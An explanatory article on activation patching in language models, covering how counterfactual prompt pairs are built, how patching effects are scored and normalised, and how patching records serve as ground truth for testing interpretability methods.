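# Ground-truth datasets for activation patching: using counterfactual prompts to validate interpretability methods

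## What is activation patching, and what would count as ground truth for it?

Activation patching is an experiment on a neural network, usually a language model. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one of its internal states with the corresponding state from a run on a slightly different prompt, and measures how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the replaced state carried information that the output depended on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

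Patching measurements can also be used to check the many other interpretability methods. Some of these need less compute than patching, and some describe a model's internal states in plain words, but most produce results with no ground truth to compare them against. A collection of patching measurements can provide it, as long as it is clear which questions the collection covers.

### The parts of a transformer

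Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Paris is the capital of" makes five tokens in a model whose vocabulary includes each of those words. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer in turn adds its output to it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector before it, the output of the layer's attention, and the output of a small feed-forward network called an MLP.

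The MLP works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier ones to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel; GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

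An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and position. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can patch: the residual stream at one position, an attention head, a layer's output or a single neuron. In "Paris is the capital of", the model has to produce "France" at the word "of", but the only word that identifies the country is "Paris", four positions earlier. The model therefore has to move information from "Paris" to "of", and patching can locate the components that carry it.

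### One patch, worked through

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate the method with "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Call the Paris sentence the original prompt, because its run is the one that the patch alters, and the Rome sentence the counterfactual prompt, because it supplies the replacement. The two line up token for token and differ in a single fact. The procedure is short:

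1. Run the model on the original prompt and note the logits for "France" and "Italy".
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt, note the same two logits, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position swap in the saved activation from the same place. Every later computation then works with the foreign vector.
4. Compare the two logits with those from the first run.

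Li and colleagues write the third run as M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)), where x is the original prompt, x′ is the counterfactual prompt, and h is the activation at the chosen layer and position.

The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit for "France" minus the logit for "Italy". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it to the alternatives in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a component raises both logits equally, its effect cancels out in the subtraction. The score also changes roughly in proportion to what a component adds to the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

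Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the original prompt and −4 on the counterfactual one. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so +4 means that the model gives "France" about 55 times the probability of "Italy". Now patch the residual stream at the position of "Paris", somewhere in the middle layers, and suppose the difference falls to −2. "Italy" is now about seven times as probable as "France", although the prompt still reads "Paris". The raw change is 6 logits. To compare it with changes on other prompt pairs, divide by the whole distance between the two unpatched runs:

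normalised effect = (original − patched) / (original − counterfactual) = (4 − (−2)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75

An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference. An effect of 1 means that, as far as these two answers go, the model behaves as if the prompt had been about Rome. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) use the same ratio for patches in the other direction and note that it typically lies between 0 and 1. It can fall outside that range. A patch that raised the difference to +5 would score −0.125, and one that lowered it to −6 would score 1.25. If the two prompts produce nearly the same logit difference before patching, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means very little.

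The effects of separate patches do not have to add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 is not the component's share of a total. For example, the residual stream one layer later, at the same position, holds much the same information and might also score 0.75.

Some patching effects are known before running the experiment. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the first token, so replacing the residual stream there is equivalent to changing the prompt, and the effect is exactly 1. At every other position it is exactly 0. After the last layer, the logits depend only on the final position, so patching at "of" has an effect of 1 and patching at "Paris" has an effect of 0. Nanda makes the same observation in *Attribution Patching* about a sentence with two names. The middle layers were the informative ones in that example, where the decisive information moved from the second mention of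 a name to the final position at around layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small. Nanda cautions that the patches track where the information about the name is, and that several different computations on that information would have produced the same results.

### Where the technique came from

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the idea behind activation patching from statistics to language models. Causal mediation analysis can measure, for example, how much of a drug's effect on a disease comes through the aspirin patients take for headaches the drug causes. In a language model, a component takes the place of the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these figures to 31.5% and 2.4%, and this change is the total effect. To find the indirect effect,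 the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt, set one component to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and measured the change in these probabilities. This intervention is now called activation patching. On one set of pronoun sentences, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked the more demanding question of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They studied a version of BERT, an earlier Google transformer, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm works out how two words are related (elms are trees) and reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". If some vector in BERT stores that word relation, then swapping in the vector from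 another example should change the output exactly when the algorithm predicts a change. They called this swap an interchange intervention and ran about 7 million of them at one location, one for every pairing of their 2,678 examples. The predictions held throughout several subsets, the largest of 98 examples, which is partial support for the algorithm.

Two studies from 2022 made the approach widely known. Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using a method they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the encoding of a prompt's subject, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", instead of using a second prompt. They then restored single activations from the noise-free run to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one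 state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Their main tool, path patching, limits the influence of a replaced activation to chosen routes through the network. They took the replacement activations from matched sentences with three unrelated names.

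Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary for activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it, and advise against "causal tracing" because some people use it only for the version with noise. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that "activation patching" can also cover interventions with zeros or noise, while "interchange intervention" implies a second input.

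The labels for the two prompts vary just as much. In *PatchLens* (2026), the "source" prompt supplies the activation and the "target" prompt receives it. Zhang and Nanda copy from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" one, whereas Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), copy from a counterfactual run into the clean one. The two directions can give different results for the same component, so anyone comparing published effects has to check which run received the patch.

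### Three things that go by the name of ground truth

Researchers use "ground truth" for at least three different things here, and each settles a different question.

One kind of ground truth is the measured effect of an intervention, which researchers find by setting an activation to a chosen value and recording how the model's output changes. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but Vig and colleagues note that a researcher can run the same sentence through a language model under any intervention. The 0.75 in the worked example is therefore the correct value for that model, prompt pair, layer, position and score, not an estimate. Li and colleagues rely on this kind of ground truth when they train explainer models, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, to predict the outcome of a patch. Gradient-based methods estimate the same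 effect, so comparing their estimates with the measured value shows how far off they are.

We can't tell from the number how the model does the task. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the reasoning behind patching to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. A component that is doing the task can fail this test if the model has a working backup for it.

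Ground truth about which components carry out a task, and what each of them computes, requires a mechanism planted in a model, by construction or training, so that the answer is known in advance. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that nobody knows the true circuits (the subsets of components and connections that perform a task) in the models people care about, so nobody can check whether a circuit-finding method finds the right ones. They therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit, because only then could they count how many of a method's proposed connections are real and how many real ones it missed. Such models are artificial, so success on them may not carry over to other models.

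The remaining kind of ground truth is a measured change in behaviour after an edit to the prompt. It shows which parts of the prompt the answer depends on, without requiring access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues delete tokens from a question, such as a planted "Hint: B", and record whether the model's answer changes.

The Paris and Rome experiment also includes a measurement of this kind. Changing one word in the prompt changes the logit difference by 8, which is the denominator of the normalised effect. The numerator comes from the intervention inside the model. Because one experiment produces both numbers, they are easy to confuse. A method that ranks "Paris" as the most important word in the prompt may be right even if patching that position at layer 20 has an effect of only 0.05, because the information may have moved to another position by that layer.

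### Why a plausible answer is not evidence

None of the three kinds of ground truth depends on whether an explanation sounds right to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and warns that a convincing but inaccurate explanation may be the worst outcome. People judge how convincing an explanation is by what they would expect a sensible model to do, so a method can produce a convincing explanation without having detected anything about the model being studied.

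The clearest demonstrations use untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper, a BERT model with random weights was run on 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted whether a review was positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. The classifier could do this because the activations retain some information about the words, but the network has no mechanism for judging sentiment. The paper collects similar results for feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other causal methods.

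Patching can also mislead in a random network. The effect it measures is real, since the output did change by that amount, but inferring a learned mechanism from it would be a mistake. Because a random network has learned nothing, it makes a good control. Vig and colleagues used this control and found that changing the profession word had a total effect of 112 in trained GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights.

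Agreement with published explanations is a weaker check than it looks. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the components of circuits from six earlier analyses. Its explanations matched the human ones fairly well. But the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial cues, so the agent might have scored well without learning much from its experiments. The human explanations were also not fully reliable. One attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, had been labelled as attending to the previous token, but over 150 text samples, that token received its strongest attention only 42% of the time.

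Ground truth is hard to establish because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test of an explanation therefore relies on a proxy, and different proxies can disagree. A patching effect exactly measures how the output changes when a given activation is replaced, but it is only a proxy for the model's mechanism.

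An explanation that sounds wrong can also be correct. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that consistently reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Nobody designing a sensible procedure for the task would include such heads, but patching two of them increased that preference.

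## How is a pair of counterfactual prompts built?

Patching can only reveal information on which the two prompts differ, so the choice of counterfactual prompt determines much of what the experiment can find. If an activation has the same value in both runs, swapping it changes nothing, even if the model relies on it heavily. For example, "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" are both completed by a country, so a component that makes the model answer with a country and not a river would probably score close to zero on that pair.

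### What makes a pair usable

Ideally, the two prompts differ in only one respect. A patch copies every difference present at the chosen layer and position, so if there are several, the measured effect doesn't show how much each contributed. Changing a single word or number can still introduce more than one difference. For example, MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes the addition problem "The sum of 27 and 64 is", with the answer 91. A counterfactual meant to vary the last digit of the first number changes 27 to 24, which gives 88. This edit also removes the carry, because 7 + 4 produces one and 4 + 4 does not. Changing 27 to 28 would have kept the carry.

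The benchmark's colour questions have a similar problem. One of them states that salmon meat is pink, asks what colour it is and offers four options. Replacing the noun makes the prompt claim that a banana is pink. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 92% of the original questions correctly, but 70% with a new noun and 72% with a new colour. When both changed together, so that the banana was yellow, it scored 96%. The likely reason is that the single changes contradict common knowledge, which is a second difference that nobody asked for. (The test set has only 50 questions, so the exact percentages are rough.)

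The two prompts also have to line up token for token. If "Buenos Aires" takes two tokens and replaces "Paris", every later word shifts by one position, and a patch at the fifth position would put the activation for "capital" where the activation for "of" should be. Mueller and colleagues therefore checked that every name in their indirect-object sentences is a single token in all the models they test. Alignment also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as one token and Gemma-2's splits it into digits. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, checks each pair for each model.

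There are a few ways to handle pairs whose prompts differ in length. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, copies activations only up to the length of the shorter prompt. This keeps the code working, but after an inserted word, the copied activations no longer line up with the same words. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses the same model response after both prompts and counts positions within the response, which works as long as the researcher only patches there.

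The expected answers should normally differ too, because the normalised effect is divided by the gap between the two unpatched runs. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) kept only pairs in which the counterfactual changed the model's prediction.

The model must also answer both prompts correctly. If it doesn't answer "Italy" when asked about Rome, the Rome run has no "Italy" to supply, and a patching effect of zero is uninformative about the component. A model can do well on the original prompts and still fail when they are changed. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, got all the colour questions right, but only 52% of them after random letters such as E, Z, F and L replaced the option labels A to D. A pair that suits one model can therefore be useless for another. However, if pairs the model gets wrong are removed, the measured patching effects describe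 only cases where it answers correctly.

Finally, each prompt needs a fixed counterfactual. A prompt can have many reasonable counterfactuals, and if two methods use different ones, their scores may differ for that reason alone. MIB chooses the counterfactual for each prompt in advance, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used MIB, follows the same rule.

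### Where the pairs come from

Prompts about facts usually come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues released with their 2022 study of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda used it and a smaller collection from the same study to make 145 pairs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. Either prompt can play either role, so they ran every pair in both directions.

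Li and colleagues also built their pairs from CounterFact, including the Paris and Rome pair. The full prompts in that pair both end with the same list of answer options (France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown") and an instruction to reply with one of them. The list makes the next token more likely to differ meaningfully between the two prompts. It also changes the task somewhat, because the model can pick the country from the list instead of producing it from memory alone.

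Sentences with two names allow much finer control. Take the example from the previous section, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Mueller and colleagues provide eight counterfactuals for every sentence of this type. Applied to Mary and John, four of them look like this:

| Change | First two names | Giver | Answer | Where the answer stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
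| None (original) | Mary, John | John | Mary | first |
| Swap the first two names | John, Mary | John | Mary | second |
| Change the giver | Mary, John | Mary | John | second |
| Do both | John, Mary | Mary | John | first |
| Bring in a third name | Mary, John | Bob | none | – |

The first four rows separate the answer's name from its place in the sentence. If a component stores only the place, "first" or "second", patching it from the "do both" prompt would have no effect, because the place is the same as in the original. Patching it from the prompt with the first two names swapped would put "second" into the original run, and the model would answer "John", which is wrong for both prompts. So a pair of prompts with the same answer can still be useful if the researcher has a specific hypothesis to test.

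MIB contains 40,000 of these sentences and three other tasks:

| Task | Number of prompts | Example | One of its counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | about 75,000 | 27 + 64 (91) | 42 + 29 (71) |
| Synthetic multiple choice | 260 | pink is option D | pink moves to option C |
| ARC science questions | about 5,000 easy and 2,500 hard | how a tiger gets its stripes (D) | options become 1 to 4 (4) |

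The ARC questions come from a school-level science test and share no template, so Mueller and colleagues changed only the order and labels of the answer options. Because the question stays the same, patches on these pairs mainly test how the model keeps track of the options. They are poorly suited to finding where the model stores the facts behind the answers, such as the fact that tigers inherit their stripes.

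People can also write counterfactuals by hand. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating falls from four stars to two. They turned 2,299 original reviews into 15,089 texts, and five workers checked each edit.

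Abraham and colleagues used the CEBaB texts to test explanation methods. They ran a model on each review and its edited version, then checked whether a method had predicted the change in output. Most methods did no better than a baseline that replaced the edited review with another real review with the same aspect ratings. The edits read naturally, but they often add or remove words, so the positions in the two versions don't line up. CEBaB therefore provides ground truth about how a model's output changes when the text is edited, but it doesn't provide patching effects.

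### How the counterfactual changes the result

Introducing a random name into the sentences about Mary and John changes the task. Mueller and colleagues note that the model then has to choose the correct name over a random one, rather than simply produce it.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much this kind of choice matters in GPT-2 small. They patched each attention head in turn over 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. One version changed only the giver, as in the third row of the table of names. Scored by logit difference, it detected three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, but only one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output. The other version kept the giver and replaced the first two names with random ones. It detected all three name movers but none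 of the steering heads, so running either version alone would have missed an important part of the mechanism.

Answering a multiple-choice question can similarly be split into choosing an option and naming its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to read the winning option from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. From activations right after the last option, the classifiers could identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. The letter became readable only near the point where the model answers.

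In MIB's pairs, moving "pink" from D to C changes which option is correct, while relabelling D as L keeps the fourth option correct and changes only its letter. Patching a component that stores the correct option's position could therefore have a large effect on the first pair but should have none on the second.

Wong and colleagues also patched the residual stream at the line break after an option, using one set of pairs with two letters exchanged and another with two contents exchanged. Once an option has moved, there are two candidates for "the same place" in the other prompt: the option with the same content and the option with the same letter. The scores below run from 0 for no recovery of the original answer's logit to 1 for full recovery:

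| What changed, and how the patch was matched | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters exchanged, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Letters exchanged, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Contents exchanged, matched by content | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Contents exchanged, matched by letter | 0.18 | 0.91 |

In Llama, the score ranges from 0.18 to 1.02, although every row patches the same type of token. When the contents are exchanged, the better way of matching positions differs between the models. A patching effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both prompts and the rule used to match their positions.

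The causal evidence for two separate stages is weaker than the classifier evidence. When Wong and colleagues patched only the part of the activation that their four-way classifier reads, the effect was negligible right after the last option for both kinds of exchange, and rose sharply only at the opening bracket before the answer. So the classifier can read the early signal, but this test did not show that the signal controls the answer letter.

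Even rewording both prompts can change which components matter. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used gradients to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of templates is unlimited.

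Bayat Makou and Niu (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason for caution about that conclusion. They grouped their inputs by frequency and also found a different circuit for each group. But the connections that most groups shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model, and repeated searches within a single group produced different circuits too. Different sets of components can therefore carry out the same computation. The result doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, because the inputs varied in frequency and not in template, but it means low overlap alone is weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

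The search can fail if the two sets of prompts are badly matched. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept one set fixed in Gemma-2-2B and varied only the contrasting set. For sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with the user, the fixed prompts were multiple-choice questions. When the contrasting prompts were ordinary web text or Wikipedia text, the method found nothing it could use to change the behaviour, because it could not separate sycophancy from the question format.

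### Matched words or random noise

Meng and colleagues used random noise in place of a second prompt. This works for any prompt and doesn't require finding a matching word of the right length. Zhang and Nanda compared it with matched replacement on GPT-2 models and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token encodings.

For the 145 pairs of facts, they patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL five layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. Across different window sizes, this peak was two to five times as high as the one with matched words. The difference matters because the noise peak was part of the evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle layers. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, the matched numbers gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four,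 and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they found some support for this in the name movers. On ordinary sentences, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. A matched replacement kept this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. Noise split the attention almost evenly, with 26% going to the correct name and 21% to the other. Restoring the steering heads that feed the name movers brought back the full logit difference after a matched replacement, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched words, and noise only where no suitable word exists. They don't claim that the earlier results with noise were illusory.

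Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison on a larger model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, which its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. They disrupted the phrase in 30 prompts, once with noise and once with neutral English words, then restored activations from the undisturbed run. The two methods gave similar results in the late layers, but noise gave much lower recovery in the early layers because the heads that normally combine the nine tokens were receiving incoherent input.

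The two methods also produced different starting points. The logit difference between French and English was about +5.5 with the Latin phrase intact, −2.4 with neutral words and −0.9 with noise, and the results with noise varied far more. A patch that gained 3.2 logits would therefore count as 50% recovery against noise and about 41% against neutral words. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the noise level from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found different circuits, as one would expect if each level amounts to a new counterfactual.

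The choice among matched replacements may matter less. Pomerants and colleagues tested four kinds of counterfactual on ESM-3, a model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. Each protein contained a segment that occurs twice, and the model could fill a gap in one copy using the other. The researchers disrupted the intact copy by substituting similar amino acids, substituting very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment or masking it. Substituting similar amino acids, the mildest change, gave the smallest circuits. The other three methods found mostly the same components plus some extra ones. A circuit found with one kind of counterfactual also still worked when the researchers tested it with another. In proteins whose two copies differed slightly, 83% of the individual neurons found with similar amino acids were found again when the researchers shuffled the segment.

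## How do prompt pairs become records of layer, position and effect?

One patch measures one layer and one position. To build a dataset, a researcher repeats the patch across the layers and positions of many prompt pairs and saves each result as a row, called a patching record. For a single pair, the procedure puts the basic patch inside a loop:

1. Check that the two prompts line up token for token.
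2. Run both prompts unpatched. Save the output scores of each run, and the counterfactual run's residual stream at every layer and position.
3. Choose a layer and a position, and patch the saved vector into a new run on the original prompt.
4. Score the patched output against the two unpatched runs, and write a row containing the pair, the layer, the position and the effect.
5. Remove the patch and return to step 3 until every layer and position has a row.

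Nanda uses this loop on the sentences about Mary and John, with the logit difference between the two names as the score. For "Paris is the capital of", the worked example had a logit difference of +4 on the original prompt and −4 on the counterfactual one. In a 12-layer model, some of the rows might look like this:

| State of the residual stream | Token | Patched logit difference | Normalised effect |
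|---|---|---|---|
| before the first layer | Paris | −4 | 1 |
| before the first layer | capital | +4 | 0 |
| after layer 6 | Paris | −2 | 0.75 |
| after layer 6 | of | +3 | 0.125 |
| after layer 12 | Paris | +4 | 0 |
| after layer 12 | of | −4 | 1 |

The values after layer 6 are invented. The other four follow from the architecture, so they can serve as a test of the code.

A model with 12 layers has 13 of these states, because one comes before the first layer. "Layer 6" can therefore mean the state that enters the layer or the one that leaves it, so a record should specify which. Five tokens and 13 states give 65 rows for this pair. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at each position would give 720 rows, and every row takes another run of the model.

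Software can do most of the record-keeping. In TransformerLens, a library for interpretability experiments, the module *transformer_lens.patching* takes a list of places to patch (for example, by layer, position and head), a function that overwrites the activation, and a function that scores the output. It can also return the list of places as a table along with the results. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend one large table with a row for each patch and a column for each way of scoring it. Extra columns add almost no computation, since most of it goes into running the model.

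### What each score hides

The choice of score can change which components look important. Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens: "France", "Italy" and "a". The table gives invented probabilities for the original run and three patches, scored in four ways.

| | France | Italy | a | Normalised effect on logit difference | Change in probability of "France" | KL divergence | Top token |
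|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 90% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | France |
| Patch A | 55% | 33% | 12% | 0.44 | −35 points | 0.36 | France |
| Patch B | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0.56 | −57 points | 0.82 | Italy |
| Patch C | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.50 | −89 points | 3.85 | a |

All three patches have similar effects when measured by logit difference, although patch C has stopped the model from naming a country at all. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive. The unpatched run strongly favours one answer, so any damage that makes the two answers equally likely will move the score towards the middle. They advise checking the two answers separately, which is only possible later if the researcher saved both logits and not just the difference.

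A logit difference ignores every token except the two it compares. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits, therefore also reports the difference between the two answers' probabilities when other tokens may take a large share of the probability. Probability differences also work for questions with many correct answers. If a war began in 1732 and the model must complete the year it ended, starting from "17", every number above 32 is acceptable. The score is the total probability of those numbers minus the total probability of the rest.

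For questions with four answer options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the average change over all four. This measure also captures the effect of a component that works by lowering the logits of the wrong options.

Probability has a different weakness because it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda observed this problem with the two heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. They patched activations from the normal sentences into runs where the giver's name had been changed. In those runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head counted as detected only if its effect was below −0.027, so one of the two heads, with an effect of −0.022, went undetected. When they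 replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected both heads using logit difference but neither using probability.

The score also affects which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, using their pairs of factual prompts. Measured by probability, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, the ratio was only 1.22. The evidence that the model recalls facts at the subject's last token therefore looks much stronger with probability than with logit difference.

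Taking the logarithm of the probability removes some of the distortion, but the log-probability stops rising once the probability is close to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda show this for GPT-2 medium completing "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The log-probability levels off after layer 17, while the logit difference can keep rising.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the patch. If p is a token's probability in the original run and q its probability in the patched run, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Zhang and Nanda, who restore activations from a clean run, use it to measure how much closer a patch brings the output to that run:

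effect = KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched)

This score detects the damage done by patch C, which the logit difference misses. However, a large divergence alone doesn't show whether the model's top prediction is now "Italy", "a" or something else. The score also includes changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift between two phrasings of the same answer.

The simplest score is whether the most probable token changes. It counts patch A as having no effect and patch B as having a full effect, although their logit differences are only 1 apart. If many components each contribute a little, this score can miss all of them, or count only the one that happens to change the top token. For these reasons, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers to measure the average share of the logit difference that a patch removes, rather than the share of predictions it flips. Heimersheim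 and Nanda still consider a yes-or-no score suitable for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

Recording several scores makes these problems easier to notice. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its own answers. They recorded changes in stated confidence and in a logit difference, and how often the first token of the rating changed. To make the last two usable, they rewrote the rating scale so that every level began with a different token.

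They then replaced the encoding of the model's answer with an average over other questions, which reduced the model's confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the activation at the line break after the answer recovered part of the original result on all three scores, while restoring the next token's activation recovered essentially none of it.

The right score also depends on which method the records will test. Gradient methods estimate small, continuous changes, so a column that only records whether the top token changed is a poor match for them. For a model that describes patching outcomes in words, "the answer changes to Italy" is easier to learn and to grade than "0.56".

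### The dataset of Li and colleagues

The dataset was designed for Li and colleagues' explainer models, which describe outcomes in words. It starts from CounterFact pairs such as the Paris and Rome prompts, each followed by the same list of possible answers. Li and colleagues then split the model into four blocks of layers and patched every token position, one block at a time. Each block contains 8 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, or 9 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B.

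For each block and position, they averaged the counterfactual run's activations over the layers in the block. In Llama's second block, this is

v = (h₈ + h₉ + … + h₁₅) / 8

where each h is the residual stream at that position in the Rome run. They wrote the same vector v into all eight layers of the Paris run. Patching a whole block changes the output more often than patching one layer, which gave them enough examples of changed answers. Averaging also meant that they could give the explainer a single vector.

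Each row contains the original prompt, the patched token, the block, the vector and a sentence with two labels. The first label is whether the most probable output changed, and the second is what the output was after the patch. If the output changed, the sentence reads "the most likely output would change to", followed by the new answer. If it didn't, the sentence gives the original answer. The dataset doesn't record the size of the effect, so a patch that nearly changes the answer gets the same label as one that does nothing.

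These are the training rows for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the number of rows in which the output changed, then the number in which it didn't.

| Patched token | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject ("Paris") | 1,101 / 102 | 448 / 101 | 373 / 130 | 64 / 114 |
| Relation ("is the capital of") | 911 / 792 | 149 / 806 | 73 / 826 | 55 / 792 |
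| Original answer in the list ("France") | 308 / 132 | 1,266 / 52 | 128 / 126 | 16 / 133 |
| Counterfactual answer in the list ("Italy") | 104 / 0 | 35 / 0 | 600 / 0 | 600 / 0 |
| Other answers in the list | 195 / 634 | 183 / 693 | 269 / 539 | 63 / 541 |

At the subject's last token, the share of changed rows falls from 92% in the first block to 36% in the last. This fits the usual view that information about the subject has moved to other positions by the late layers. But Li and colleagues chose which rows to keep, so 92% is not the probability that a patch at this token in the first block changes the answer.

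Most patches in the full sweep left the output unchanged, while patches at a few combinations of token and block always changed it. A model trained on the full sweep could have scored well by learning those combinations and answering "unchanged" everywhere else. The researchers therefore discarded rows until the two labels were about equally common and no combination dominated. For example, if a sweep had 2,000 changed and 8,000 unchanged rows, keeping 2,000 of each would raise the share of changed rows from 20% to 50%, although the patched model's behaviour would be the same. Readers can recover the original frequencies only if they know how many rows with each label were discarded at each combination.

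Rebalancing made the training set nearly even overall, with 6,941 changed and 6,513 unchanged rows. Li and colleagues describe an even split at each token position and block, but most of these combinations are far from even, so much of the shortcut remains. Guessing the more common training label for each token type and block would be right on 82% of the 5,600 test rows. This method requires knowing which option in the list is the counterfactual answer, and the explainer isn't given that directly. Treating that option like the other wrong answers would still be right on about 75% of the test rows. An explainer has to beat these figures before its score is evidence that it has learned anything specific about the activation.

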